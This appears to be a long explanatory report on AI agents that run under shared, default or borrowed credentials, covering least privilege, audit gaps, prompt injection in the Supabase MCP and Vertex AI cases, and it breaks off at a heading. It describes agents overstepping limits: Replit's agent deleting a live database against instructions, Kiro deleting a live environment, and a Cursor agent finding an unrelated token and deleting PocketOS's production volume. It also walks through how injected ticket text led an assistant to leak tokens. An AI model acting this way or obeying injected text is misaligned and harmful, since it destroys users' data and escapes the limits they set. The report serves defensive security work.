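# AI agents that inherit service-account authority: least privilege, audit logs, and the missing record of prompts and reasoning

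## Accounts, permissions and audit logs: what changes when an agent uses them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a software loop, choosing and making tool calls to carry out a task. A tool call is a request that makes another system read, write, send or run something, such as a query to a customer database or a message to a mail server. The software around the model, called the harness, builds the model's prompts, runs its tool calls and keeps its history. Many harnesses connect to tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard.

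Most of the systems that receive these calls predate agents. They accept requests from accounts that hold permissions, so an agent needs an account's permissions to do anything in them. Often it gets these from an account or token that somebody set up for a person or another program, and such permissions are the agent's inherited authority. This arrangement is quick to set up but has two drawbacks. The agent can often do much more than its task needs. And when somebody later asks why the agent acted, the receiving system's log contains the account and the call, but seldom the prompt that led to the call or the model's reasoning. The Australian Cyber Security Centre released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) jointly with the American cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and Britain. It has separate headings for "privilege risks" and "accountability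 risks".

### Accounts, tokens and scopes

An account is a named identity in a computer system, which keeps a list of what each account may do. When a request arrives, the system first establishes which account it comes from (authentication) and then decides whether that account may do what the request asks (authorisation).

Much of the vocabulary appears in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial paper that work on AI agents still cites. It defines a "principal", the entity that receives permissions, as the "unit of accountability" in a computer system. In one of its examples, an airline lets a reservations clerk make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline withholds that permission from the reservations clerk so that a police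 request for a list reaches the right level of management. The glossary also defines a "protection group", a principal that several people may use. The unit of accountability is then the whole group, and the system cannot tell its members apart.

People usually prove who they are with a password, but programs more often present a token, a digital credential that a system accepts as proof of permission. The simplest kind is the static API key, a long secret string. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that anyone who holds such a key can use it, so the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from one that an attacker has taken over. Better tokens carry a scope, a list of the operations or resources that the token permits. Scopes are coarse, though. One called "email.send" lets its holder send email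 without restricting the recipient, the content or the task.

A service account belongs to software rather than a person and usually has fixed permissions. For example, a program that prints invoices overnight must read the orders table when no one is there to log in, so an engineer gives it its own account.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Least privilege is one of eight design principles in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper. It means giving a user or program only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to audit if somebody misuses a permission. When only one program can read the customer table, an investigator looking into a leak of customer data knows where to start.

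Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should distrust any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. The source is no longer obvious when an agent makes the request, because it could be the account, the agent, the employee who typed the task or whoever wrote a document that the agent has just read.

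Organisations were bad at applying least privilege well before they had agents. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis of cloud systems, in which identities used only 1% of the permissions they held, and another study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub were over-privileged. They say the excess persists because those who hold it rarely use it, so nobody notices.

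### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of how excess permission causes harm without any break-in. It describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and kept it in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in a file in SYSX, so the engineers gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

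The company's billing records were also in SYSX. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. When the compiler tried to open that file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The operating system checked the request against the compiler's authority, when the customer's was the one that mattered. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who started it and the license. The compiler had no way to indicate which one a given write should use. A confused deputy, in the sense the field took from this story, is a program induced to use its own authority for someone who lacks it.

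The obvious fixes were inadequate. Banning the billing file's name would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and banning the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. The engineers added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies another for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file therefore cannot direct the debugging output there.

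### From a fixed program to one that chooses

A service account with generous permissions was tolerable for a fixed program because the program's code limited how it used them. An engineer could read the invoice printer's code and see that it runs one query against one table. Letting its account also delete that table would be careless, but no line of the code does so. Surapani and colleagues write that a conventional service account "runs a stable program against predefined resources". A fixed program could still do damage, as Hardy's compiler did when it destroyed the billing file, but someone could have checked every place where the compiler wrote a file.

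With an agent, there is no such code to review. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a web-browsing agent told to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a site where programmers keep code and lists of problems to fix. The right permissions for this task are easy to state: the agent may open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and may touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. But nobody could have stated them before the task arrived, and they are wrong for the next task, which is to summarise the issue.

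Fixed permissions have to cover every task in advance, so they are too broad for nearly all of them. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub through MCP. With the older, broad kind of GitHub token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two tools, both read-only, to summarise one repository's open issues. A token narrow enough for that task would not let it do the next one, repairing broken code. Agents also don't reliably choose the less privileged tool when they have a choice. In a test of 544 scenarios that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases where a less privileged one would have been enough. An agent can therefore use permissions that the old program held but never used, at least where the harness offers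 a tool that reaches them.

The other change is that an agent's choices depend on what it reads. Prompt injection is text in that material that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides in his CV an instruction to ignore what came before and approve him. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by keeping commands and data strictly apart. Language models can't be fixed this way, because they process everything in the prompt as text from which to predict more text. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully repair the fault, as engineers can with Hardy's confused deputy. He advises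 designers to assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed and to limit what the attacker can then reach. He also passes on the rule that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. A shared service account breaks this rule, because its permissions stay the same whether the agent is reading a manager's request or a stranger's email.

Surapani and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential, authenticates the caller correctly and pays. It has no way to detect that a stranger's email prompted the payment.

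Banning agents from following any text they find during a task would also break useful agents. Christodorescu and colleagues note that an agent has to read a tool's documentation to use the tool, and that an agent summarising one issue may sensibly follow a link to another. These cases differ from an attack in the source of the text and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor means of establishing the source.

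### Where an agent's authority comes from

Agents get their permissions in four main ways.

- With a shared service account, the agent uses an account that other software already uses, and has whatever permissions that software needed.
- With a platform default identity, the cloud platform on which the agent runs assigns it an account automatically, with permissions that the platform's maker chose.
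- With a person's own credentials, the agent runs on the login or token of an employee and can do what that employee can do.
- With a delegated token of its own, the agent holds limited authority that a person or program has passed to it (this passing is called delegation), and the token can name both the agent and the person it acts for.

Surveys suggest that many organisations run agents under shared or human accounts. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 43% of organisations said they use shared service accounts for agents, 31% said they let agents operate under human identities, and 52% said they use workload identities, which belong to a running program. Some gave more than one answer. 74% said that agents often receive more access than they need. The survey had only 228 respondents, and Aembit,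 a company that sells identity management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture. A separate Cloud Security Alliance survey similarly found that agents most often authenticate with static API keys, passwords and shared service accounts.

### Three records

"The logs" can mean any of three records. The action log records which account made which call, when, and with what result. The prompt record contains the instructions and other text the model was given before it acted, including any documents and tool results. The reasoning record contains the text the model produced while working out what to do.

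The records of what an agent did and why tend to be kept in different places. The database or mail server writes the action log, and it can record only the token and request it receives. The prompt and reasoning stay with the harness or the company that runs the model, if anyone keeps them. This hardly mattered for a fixed program, because an engineer who saw a strange query in the log could search the code for the line that issued it. For an agent, the closest equivalent to that line is the text the model had in its context at the time. If the harness discards that text, running the agent again is a poor substitute, since the same prompt can produce different output. David C therefore suggests that operators log tool calls and, potentially, the model's full input and output.

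Surapani and colleagues say the missing link creates an "attribution gap", in which calls carry a valid credential but nobody can trace them to a task a human authorized. They consider such a call more dangerous than one with no credential, because it looks legitimate. They cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems. In the survey that Aembit paid for, 68% of respondents could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's.

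### An invented example: svc-support

The following case is invented. A company that sells home broadband has a support agent. Staff type requests to it in a chat window, and it also works through the tickets that customers send in. It runs as "svc-support", a service account that an engineer created some years earlier for a program that copies customer records into a reporting system every night. That program needed to read the whole customer table, so the account can read the whole customer table. The nightly program still uses it. One afternoon the database adds this line to its action log:

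`2026-09-15 14:07:32   svc-support   READ   customers   4,812 rows   OK`

The database did nothing wrong. The token was valid and the account had the permission. But very different histories fit the line. Perhaps a manager asked how many customers were still on an old tariff, and the agent fetched all of them in order to count. Or perhaps a ticket from a stranger contained a paragraph telling the agent to collect customers' addresses, and the agent obeyed. An investigator who has only this line cannot establish:

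- Who asked. A manager, a customer or the old nightly program could have set off the read, and all of them appear as svc-support.
- In what words. A request for a number and a request for a list of names can end in the same query.
- After reading what. The model may have had one chat message in front of it or forty tickets, and any of the forty could have contained the instruction.
- With whose approval. The harness may have asked somebody to confirm the call, or a standing rule may have let it through. Even a stored click would be modest evidence, given a figure that Parkinson and colleagues cite from one vendor, whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent.
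- Why. A database can count its own rows and return a single number, so even in the innocent version it is unclear why the agent fetched 4,812 customer records.

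## Agents that run under a shared or default service account: Supabase and Google Vertex AI

Security researchers have shown that something similar to the svc-support case can happen on real products. In 2025 a group called General Analysis described how text in a customer's support ticket could lead a developer's coding assistant to expose private tables in a Supabase database. The assistant used a powerful account that the developer had chosen. In 2026 a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks examined the account that Google attaches by default to agents on its Vertex AI platform, and found that it could read every stored file in the customer's project. Both were demonstrations, and neither team reported a real victim.

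### Row-level security

Supabase hosts Postgres databases for web and mobile applications. These applications commonly keep all their customers' records in the same tables, so one table might hold every support ticket. Permissions on whole tables can't keep customers' records separate, because a customer allowed to read the ticket table could read everyone's tickets. Row-level security adds a condition, called a policy, that Postgres applies to each row. The policy on the ticket table might require the customer number in the row to match that of the signed-in user. With this policy, a customer who asks for all tickets gets only her own.

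The policies that apply to a request depend on its role. According to Supabase's *API keys*, every request carries a key, and the role depends on that key. The publishable key, which anyone can extract from a web page's code, gives a visitor the role "anon" and a signed-in user the role "authenticated". The secret key gives the role "service_role", which has full access to the project's data and skips every row-level policy. When a policy excludes rows, Postgres leaves them out without any notice in the reply, so the same query returns more rows under service_role than under anon.

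Some programs need a role like this. A nightly backup has to copy every row, and Supabase also lists scheduled jobs, data synchronisation and administrators' tools among the proper uses. But it says that servers and back-office tools that hold the key should run their own authorisation checks first. For example, an engineer who writes a refund page can make it confirm that the employee works in billing before it fetches an order, which moves the check from the database into the program's code. A coding assistant that writes its own queries has no such check unless somebody builds one into the harness.

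Supabase notes that an API key can distinguish between applications but not between users. All secret keys map to the same service_role, so the Postgres role doesn't show whether a query came from the backup or from an assistant.

### The support ticket

*Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025), a short commentary that quotes General Analysis's scenario at length, brought it to a wide audience. In the scenario, a developer uses Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, and has connected the assistant to a Supabase project through MCP. The developer asks for the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions for the assistant to copy a private table, which holds tokens for other services, into the ticket as a reply. If the assistant follows them, the customer who wrote the ticket can open it and read the tokens.

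The access-control company Pomerium sets out which database role each party had. With the roles filled in, the scenario runs as follows.

| Step | Who wanted it | Role used | What the role allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer files a ticket | The customer | anon | Creating one's own ticket and messages |
| The assistant fetches the tickets | The developer | service_role | Any query on any table |
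| The assistant reads the private table | The customer | service_role | Any query on any table |
| The assistant adds the contents to the ticket | The customer | service_role | Any query on any table |
| The customer opens the ticket | The customer | anon | Seeing the messages in one's own ticket |

The third and fourth steps make the assistant a confused deputy, because the customer wanted the data and only the assistant had permission to fetch it. Pomerium points out that every step was within the permissions of the role that carried it out.

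The human support staff had a fourth role that let them read and answer tickets but not open the sensitive tables. If the assistant had run under that role, Postgres would have blocked it from reading the token table, even if the ticket had completely fooled the model. David C's rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under that rule, the assistant would have had only the customer's anon role, which has even less access. Neither measure requires the model to recognise an attack, so both are worth more than any improvement in the model's judgement.

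Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a model that has access to private data, reads text that an outsider may have written, and can send data out. Users often create this combination by accident when they connect several tools to one assistant. Supabase's MCP server, which turns the assistant's tool calls into database operations, supplies all three elements by itself, because the assistant reads the outsider's text in the ticket and can send data out by replying to it. Setting the server to read-only removes the third element, since the assistant can no longer write a reply into the ticket. Willison still thought the risk of a read-only connection "enormous", presumably because the assistant may have other tools that can send data out.

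An investigator would have slightly more evidence here than in the svc-support case, because the injected instruction is a row in the database and survives unless somebody deletes the ticket. But an action log would contain only a successful read and a successful insert by service_role, with nothing to connect them to that ticket or to any of the others the assistant fetched at the same time.

### Supabase's answer

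The first reply came from a Supabase engineer in July 2025 on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. The engineer wrote that Supabase had begun to recommend read-only mode in its documentation a few weeks earlier. It had also changed the server to wrap query results in text discouraging the model from following instructions inside them. In Supabase's tests, the published attacks then no longer worked even on weaker models. The engineer called these measures mitigations and described prompt injection as generally unsolved. The engineer also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or answered its messages.

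Another Hacker News commenter objected that asking a model to ignore instructions was the wrong kind of barrier. The commenter argued that a sound system would use one model context to read tickets and another to issue database queries, with ordinary code between them to enforce the rules. Cursor can't work this way because it keeps everything in a single context. Supabase later recommended a similar design, CaMeL, to customers who control the whole system around the model.

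Supabase published its considered reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, in September 2025. The company concedes most of the criticism, acknowledging that anyone who connects an agent to a live database without further safeguards risks a leak, and that its own guardrails had reduced the risk but not removed it. It contests two points.

It says, first, that nobody has reported a Supabase customer losing data through MCP. This is weak evidence of safety, because a leak of this kind consists of permitted queries under a valid role, so a victim would have little reason to notice it.

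Supabase also objects to the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security. It writes that the policies "remain fully enforced", and adds that the server may operate with higher privileges, as it did in this case. Both statements are true in a narrow sense, because Postgres kept enforcing the policies but doesn't apply them to service_role. The disagreement is about whether to blame the protocol or the choice of role. In either case, the server could read the tokens in the private table.

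Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live records of real customers. It recommends using a separate development database or a copy with disguised personal details. This would work, since an assistant misled by a ticket could then expose only invented tokens. But Supabase admits at the start of the same post that many people who build software with AI assistants have no separate development database and no security team, which makes them the least likely to follow the advice. The company also recommends that users approve each tool call by hand, but predicts that they will tire of it.

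### What Supabase has changed since

In September 2025, Supabase listed planned improvements, including tokens with finer permissions, a stricter setting for projects that hold real customer data, and a way to run MCP under an application's existing row-level policies. It did not yet host an MCP server.

As of May 2026, a developer signs in through a browser and grants the assistant access to an organisation's projects. Supabase describes the server as operating with the developer's permissions, which is closer to an agent borrowing a person's login than to the service_role key in General Analysis's scenario. The ticket attack is much the same under either description, because the assistant can query the private table if the developer is allowed to.

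How much access a developer starts with depends on where they copied the server's address from. In the July 2026 version of the server's public code repository, Supabase recommends read-only mode and a limit to a single project "by default", but the basic address printed there for connecting an assistant includes neither setting. Without the project limit, the server can reach every project in the organisation. Supabase says the address in its dashboard comes with the settings filled in.

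The company Snap hosts a copy of a newer version of the documentation, *Supabase MCP Server*, for its own cloud service. This version drops the blanket advice against using production data. Under the new guidance, developers may connect a production project when the task requires it, but should then limit the server to that project, make it read-only, switch off unneeded tools and use the narrowest query that answers the question. Tokens for automated use can now be limited to the permissions the chosen tools need, which fulfils at least part of the 2025 plan. Developers who register their own application for the connection must still grant it write access to everything.

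The server in this version can also ask for confirmation before it runs SQL (the language of database queries) that it classifies as destructive. This helps against an agent that tries to delete a table, but it probably would not have interrupted the ticket attack, which reads one table and adds a row to another. According to Snap's copy, some programs confirm automatically, so a recorded confirmation doesn't prove that a person gave it.

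Supabase plans to retire the service_role key by the end of 2026 in favour of the newer secret keys, which don't work in a browser. A company can issue a separate secret key for each program and replace one without affecting the others. But the new keys use the same database role and bypass the same policies, so an assistant that holds one can read as much as before.

### The account that Google supplies

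Google Cloud customers can run AI agents on Vertex AI in Agent Engine, which Google's newer documentation calls Agent Runtime. An agent there needs an account to call other Google services. If the customer doesn't name one, the agent runs as a "service agent", which is a service account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can reach a customer's resources. The term doesn't refer to AI agents. Google decides what a service agent may do.

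Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes an attempt to find out how far this account's permissions extended. Unit 42 is the research team at Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for securing agents and advertises them in the same report. The researchers wrote an agent of their own, equipped it with a tool that revealed the service agent's credentials, and deployed it. They then used the credentials to see what they opened:

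- In the customer's own project, they could list and read the contents of every storage bucket, the containers in which Google Cloud keeps files.
- On Google's side, they could download restricted software images that form the core of the service, and list others that they had not known about. Google's system refused the same requests from an ordinary user account.
- In a separate project that Google runs for each deployed agent, they found files about the deployment. These named some of Google's internal storage. The researchers tried to open one such bucket and failed.

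They also found that the token's scopes extended to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and that customers could not edit them. The scopes alone did not grant access to those services. A Google token gives access to a resource only if the scope covers it and the account itself has permission, and Google gives the service agent no permission for those services by default. Unit 42 acknowledges that this is an effective boundary and treats the broad scopes as a latent risk. If an administrator later gave the account access to some documents, the scopes would not limit that access.

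The permissions Unit 42 reports for the customer's storage allow reading and listing. Google also told the researchers that separate controls prevent the service agent from altering the images Google uses to run all customers' agents, so one customer's malicious agent could not have infected another's that way.

How serious this is depends on how an attacker gets in. Unit 42's researchers built the malicious agent themselves, so their experiment starts with hostile code already running in the customer's project. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026), a 31 March entry in its AI incident monitor, gives the impression that they attacked someone else's agents. Unit 42 suggests that hostile code could get into a project if a company deployed a ready-made agent shared by another developer without knowing everything it does.

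A benign agent on the default account has the same permissions. Whether prompt injection could make it misuse them depends on its tools. An agent that can only look up the weather cannot open a storage bucket, but one that can write and run its own code may well be able to. Unit 42 did not test this, so the Vertex AI case is good evidence of how much the account could access, but much weaker evidence about prompt injection.

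### Why the default is broad

XM Cyber, another security company, found related weaknesses in Vertex AI that let someone with minimal permissions take over more powerful service agents. According to XM Cyber, these accounts often receive permissions across a whole project automatically because Google's services can't function without them, and customers seldom see them. When XM Cyber reported its findings, Google replied that the services were "working as intended".

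That reply makes some sense, because Google has to write the role before it knows what any customer's agent will do. If the default were narrow, the first agent that had to read a file would stop with a permission error, and the customer would have to work out which permission was missing. A broad default works immediately, but the harm it can do appears only when something goes wrong, perhaps long after the engineer who deployed the agent has moved on.

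This explains why a platform would grant some access to storage, but it is a poor reason to grant access to all of it. An agent that reads files usually needs only particular buckets, and Google could ask the customer to name them when deploying the agent.

### What Google changed

After Unit 42 shared its findings, Google rewrote its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how, and recommended that customers use their own service account. Google also changed the deployment procedure in its agent development kit, so Unit 42's published code may no longer work. Unit 42 does not report that Google removed any permissions from the default role.

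According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, agents still ran as the Google-managed service agent in August 2026 unless the customer specified another account, and the agents that a customer deployed shared their service accounts.

An engineer who brings their own account creates a service account with limited permissions, such as read access to one bucket, and specifies it when deploying the agent. Someone who steals the account's credentials can then read only that bucket. The engineer has to work out which permissions the agent needs and revise them when its task changes. Five agents sharing a limited account can do less damage than five sharing the default one, but if the action log records only the account, an investigator still can't tell from it which agent made a call.

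Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes a newer option that deals with both by giving each agent its own identity. The identity starts with access to little more than the agent's own logs, sessions, memory and models, and the customer adds whatever else the task requires. By default, its tokens work only in the environment where the agent runs. With these limits, the credentials stolen in Unit 42's experiment would have given access to far less and would have failed outside the agent's environment. Google Cloud adds that developers can't create long-lived keys for such an identity, as they can for a service account.

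Agent identity also improves the action log. If the customer has turned logging on, the log lists both the agent and the user when the agent acts on a user's behalf, and only the agent when it acts on its own authority. The log does not include the prompt that led to the call in either case.

However, a customer has to request an agent identity when creating the agent, or the agent will run under the shared account. Google Cloud also lets an administrator grant a role to every agent in a project or organisation with one command. It suggests using this for routine permissions such as writing logs, and granting access to data agent by agent. An administrator could still use the command to give every agent access to storage, and they would then all have the same excessive access even though each had its own identity.

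### A chosen account and a supplied one

The developer in General Analysis's scenario chose to connect the assistant with elevated access, and Supabase clearly documents what a secret key can do. A Google customer who accepts the default service account makes no such choice and may not know that the account exists. Reviewers who ask engineers which credentials they gave their agents would therefore find the Supabase problem but could easily miss the Google one. On Vertex AI, they have to look up the identity each agent actually runs under, which is shown in the Google Cloud console.

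The contrast is limited, because a developer who pastes Supabase's basic address into an editor is also accepting a default. Both companies responded to criticism by improving their documentation and offering narrower settings, but both left at least one easy route to broad access. Customers have to narrow that access themselves, and many of them will never read the documentation.

The two cases differ in which defences help. In the Supabase scenario, the attacker controls only some text, so the model might ignore the text, the developer might refuse to approve the query, or the role might forbid it. In Unit 42's experiment, the attacker controls the agent's code, so warnings to the model are useless, and so is any approval step that the agent's own code is supposed to carry out. The remaining defences are limits on the account's permissions and on whether its token works elsewhere. Limits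 on the account are therefore the only one of these defences that applies in both cases.

### How common shared accounts are

Two demonstrations can't establish how many organisations run agents like this, and the evidence on that comes mostly from surveys. The 43% figure for shared service accounts comes from the survey that Aembit paid for, whose sample was so small that random sampling error alone would put the true figure anywhere between about 37% and 49%. Even that range assumes that the respondents are a random sample of organisations, and people who answer a survey about agent security may well have thought about the subject more than most.

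The 43% is also a share of organisations, not of agents. A company with one agent on a shared account and fifty on their own accounts counts the same as a company that runs everything under one login. The categories overlap too. Google's default service agent belongs to a running service and is shared by several agents, so one respondent might reasonably call it a workload identity and another a shared account.

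Most respondents in this survey couldn't clearly tell an agent's actions from a person's, so they may not know which accounts their agents use. XM Cyber suggests that customers seldom notice the accounts that platforms supply. If so, the survey may well miss some of these accounts and understate the problem.

The sponsor's interest could bias the results in the other direction, because a company that sells identity management benefits from alarming answers. The finding that agents often receive more access than they need is especially vulnerable to this bias, because "often" and "need" are matters of judgement. Which kinds of account a company uses is a more factual question, and the Alliance's other survey also suggests that the practice is common, so that conclusion seems safe. Even if the true figure were half what Aembit's respondents reported, the practice would still be in use at about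 one organisation in five.

The figure that Surapani and colleagues cite, that 28% of organisations can trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their systems, also needs to be read with care. A company that can do this in nine systems out of ten falls outside the 28%, so the figure doesn't show that the other 72% can't trace anything. On the other hand, some companies may say they can trace actions when they can't. A human sponsor is also usually the person responsible for an agent, who may not be the person who typed the request. A company could therefore truthfully place itself among the 28% and still be unable to say who asked svc-support for 4,812 customer records.

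Counts from the platforms would be more informative than another survey about how many agents run on shared accounts. Google's interface shows which identity each deployed agent runs under, including the default service agent if the customer has not replaced it. A company can use this to count its own agents on shared accounts in an afternoon, and Google could presumably publish the proportion for all its customers.

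## Agents that act with an engineer's own credentials: the Amazon Kiro and PocketOS incidents

A coding agent on an engineer's computer often doesn't need its own account because it runs commands in a terminal where the engineer has already logged in to the cloud provider. It can also read files where the engineer may have left tokens from earlier jobs. The agent's calls look like the engineer's to the systems that receive them.

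This arrangement has already caused damage. In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had told it to change nothing. Two later incidents show the role of permissions more clearly. In December 2025 an agent at Amazon, working with an engineer's permissions, interrupted one of the company's services. In April 2026 another agent deleted a small company's production database using a token it had found in a file. No one has reported an attacker in either case, so the defences against prompt injection would have made no difference.

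### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

Kiro is Amazon's coding agent, and engineers at AWS, the company's cloud business, use it on AWS itself. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, relaying a February 2026 Financial Times report, engineers let Kiro make certain changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the machines and settings the service ran on. The interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times based its report on four unnamed people.

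Rebuilding an environment from scratch is an ordinary way to repair a broken test system, since nobody depends on it. If the system is live, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

According to the same report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them that person's permissions. AWS normally required a second person to approve such a change, but these engineers could go ahead without that approval.

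Amazon publicly replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a "misconfigured role", not AI. An AWS role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily. Amazon said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

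The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving a different coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon disputes this more firmly, calling the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But Amazon also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", so something probably did go wrong where customers could not see it.

The two accounts of the December event are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive repair and a badly configured role can allow the agent to carry it out.

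### The missing second approval

Two approvals could have stopped the deletion. Kiro asks its user for permission before it acts, unless the user has changed that setting. AWS also normally asked for a second engineer's approval. The second engineer is the better check, because the user has already decided to hand the job to the agent and tends to click through its requests.

Amazon's reply doesn't make clear whether the engineer approved the deletion or had told Kiro not to ask for approval. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". That suggests nobody was checking each step, though the employee was speaking about the outages in general.

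Kiro's plan depended on one permission, the role's right to delete the live environment. Without it, the plan would have ended in a permission error, and the engineer would have had a chance to ask what Kiro was trying to do. AWS can't simply abolish that permission, because somebody must occasionally delete a live environment. Parkinson and colleagues suggest that if nobody can undo the misuse of a permission, the system should either forbid the permission or require approval for each use.

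Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. How much this helps depends on what the reviewer approves. If she has to approve each destructive command, she would see "delete the environment" and could object. But if she approves an afternoon's access so that an engineer can fix a fault, she does so before the agent has chosen a fix.

Outsiders can reconstruct very little of this. The Financial Times mentions an internal postmortem, but the public argument relies on unnamed employees and company statements. An action log could show which role deleted the environment and when. To judge whether the engineer or the agent made the mistake, an investigator would also need the engineer's request, Kiro's proposed steps and any approval the engineer gave.

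### PocketOS and a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026 an agent in Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the service for trying out changes. PocketOS's founder described the next steps a day later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*):

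1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch in staging.
2. Without being asked, it chose to fix this by deleting a volume, which is a unit of disk storage on Railway.
3. It searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task.
4. It sent Railway one request, called volumeDelete, with the volume's identifier. Railway deleted the volume immediately.

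The volume held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS restored a backup that was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) describes an outage of more than 30 hours, but Crane's post gives 30 hours as the time he had been waiting to hear whether Railway could recover the data. By then his customers were already working from the old backup.

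Railway recovered the deleted data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April announcement of the recovery. Many readers will know only his first post, which he wrote when he still believed that three months of records might be permanently lost.

### What the token allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses where customers reach a service. He says Railway didn't warn him when he created it that it could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it if he had known. He calls every Railway token "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited access, and says customers can't restrict one by operation, environment or resource.

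In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's head of solutions, Abdelwahab, replies that narrower tokens existed, but this one had account scope, "the maximum access possible". He accepts part of the blame on Railway's behalf, because its token-creation page didn't make the choice obvious and the easiest path produced the broadest token.

Each of them is right about a different kind of limit. In Railway's *Public API*, the tokens that a customer can create in the dashboard differ in where they work, but none is limited to one kind of operation, such as managing domains. Railway also offers OAuth, which lets a user grant an outside program selected permissions and choose both the projects and the level of access. The table shows how each choice would probably have affected the agent's request.

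| Credential | Where it works | Would it have stopped the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach | No, this is the kind the agent found |
| Workspace token | One workspace, with all its projects | No, if production was in that workspace |
| Project token for production | One environment of one project | Probably not |
| Project token for staging | One environment of one project | Probably, but it could not manage the live service's domains |
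| OAuth grant with viewer access | Projects the user selects | Probably, but it presumably could not change domains either |

The table casts doubt on Abdelwahab's claim that "the right scope existed". Crane's domains presumably belonged to the live service, so the narrowest suitable dashboard token would have been one for production, where the database was. The agent's request would have failed with a token that could manage domains but not delete volumes, but no dashboard token seems to have offered that combination.

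In the Railway help forum thread *API token read only access*, a customer named mariocodesforfun had asked whether Railway offered a read-only token, and the reply was that tokens should inherit the user's access. Another customer later asked for a read-only token specifically for use with AI agents.

The token's location mattered as much as its scope, because nobody had given the token to the agent. Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's "effective authority" as everything it can cause to happen, including through any credential within its reach. By that definition, the PocketOS agent had authority to delete the production database as soon as it could read the file containing the token. An administrator who listed only the accounts and tools that PocketOS had set up for the agent would have missed this. The administrator would also have had to search the agent's files for tokens, as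 the agent did.

### The backups and the undo

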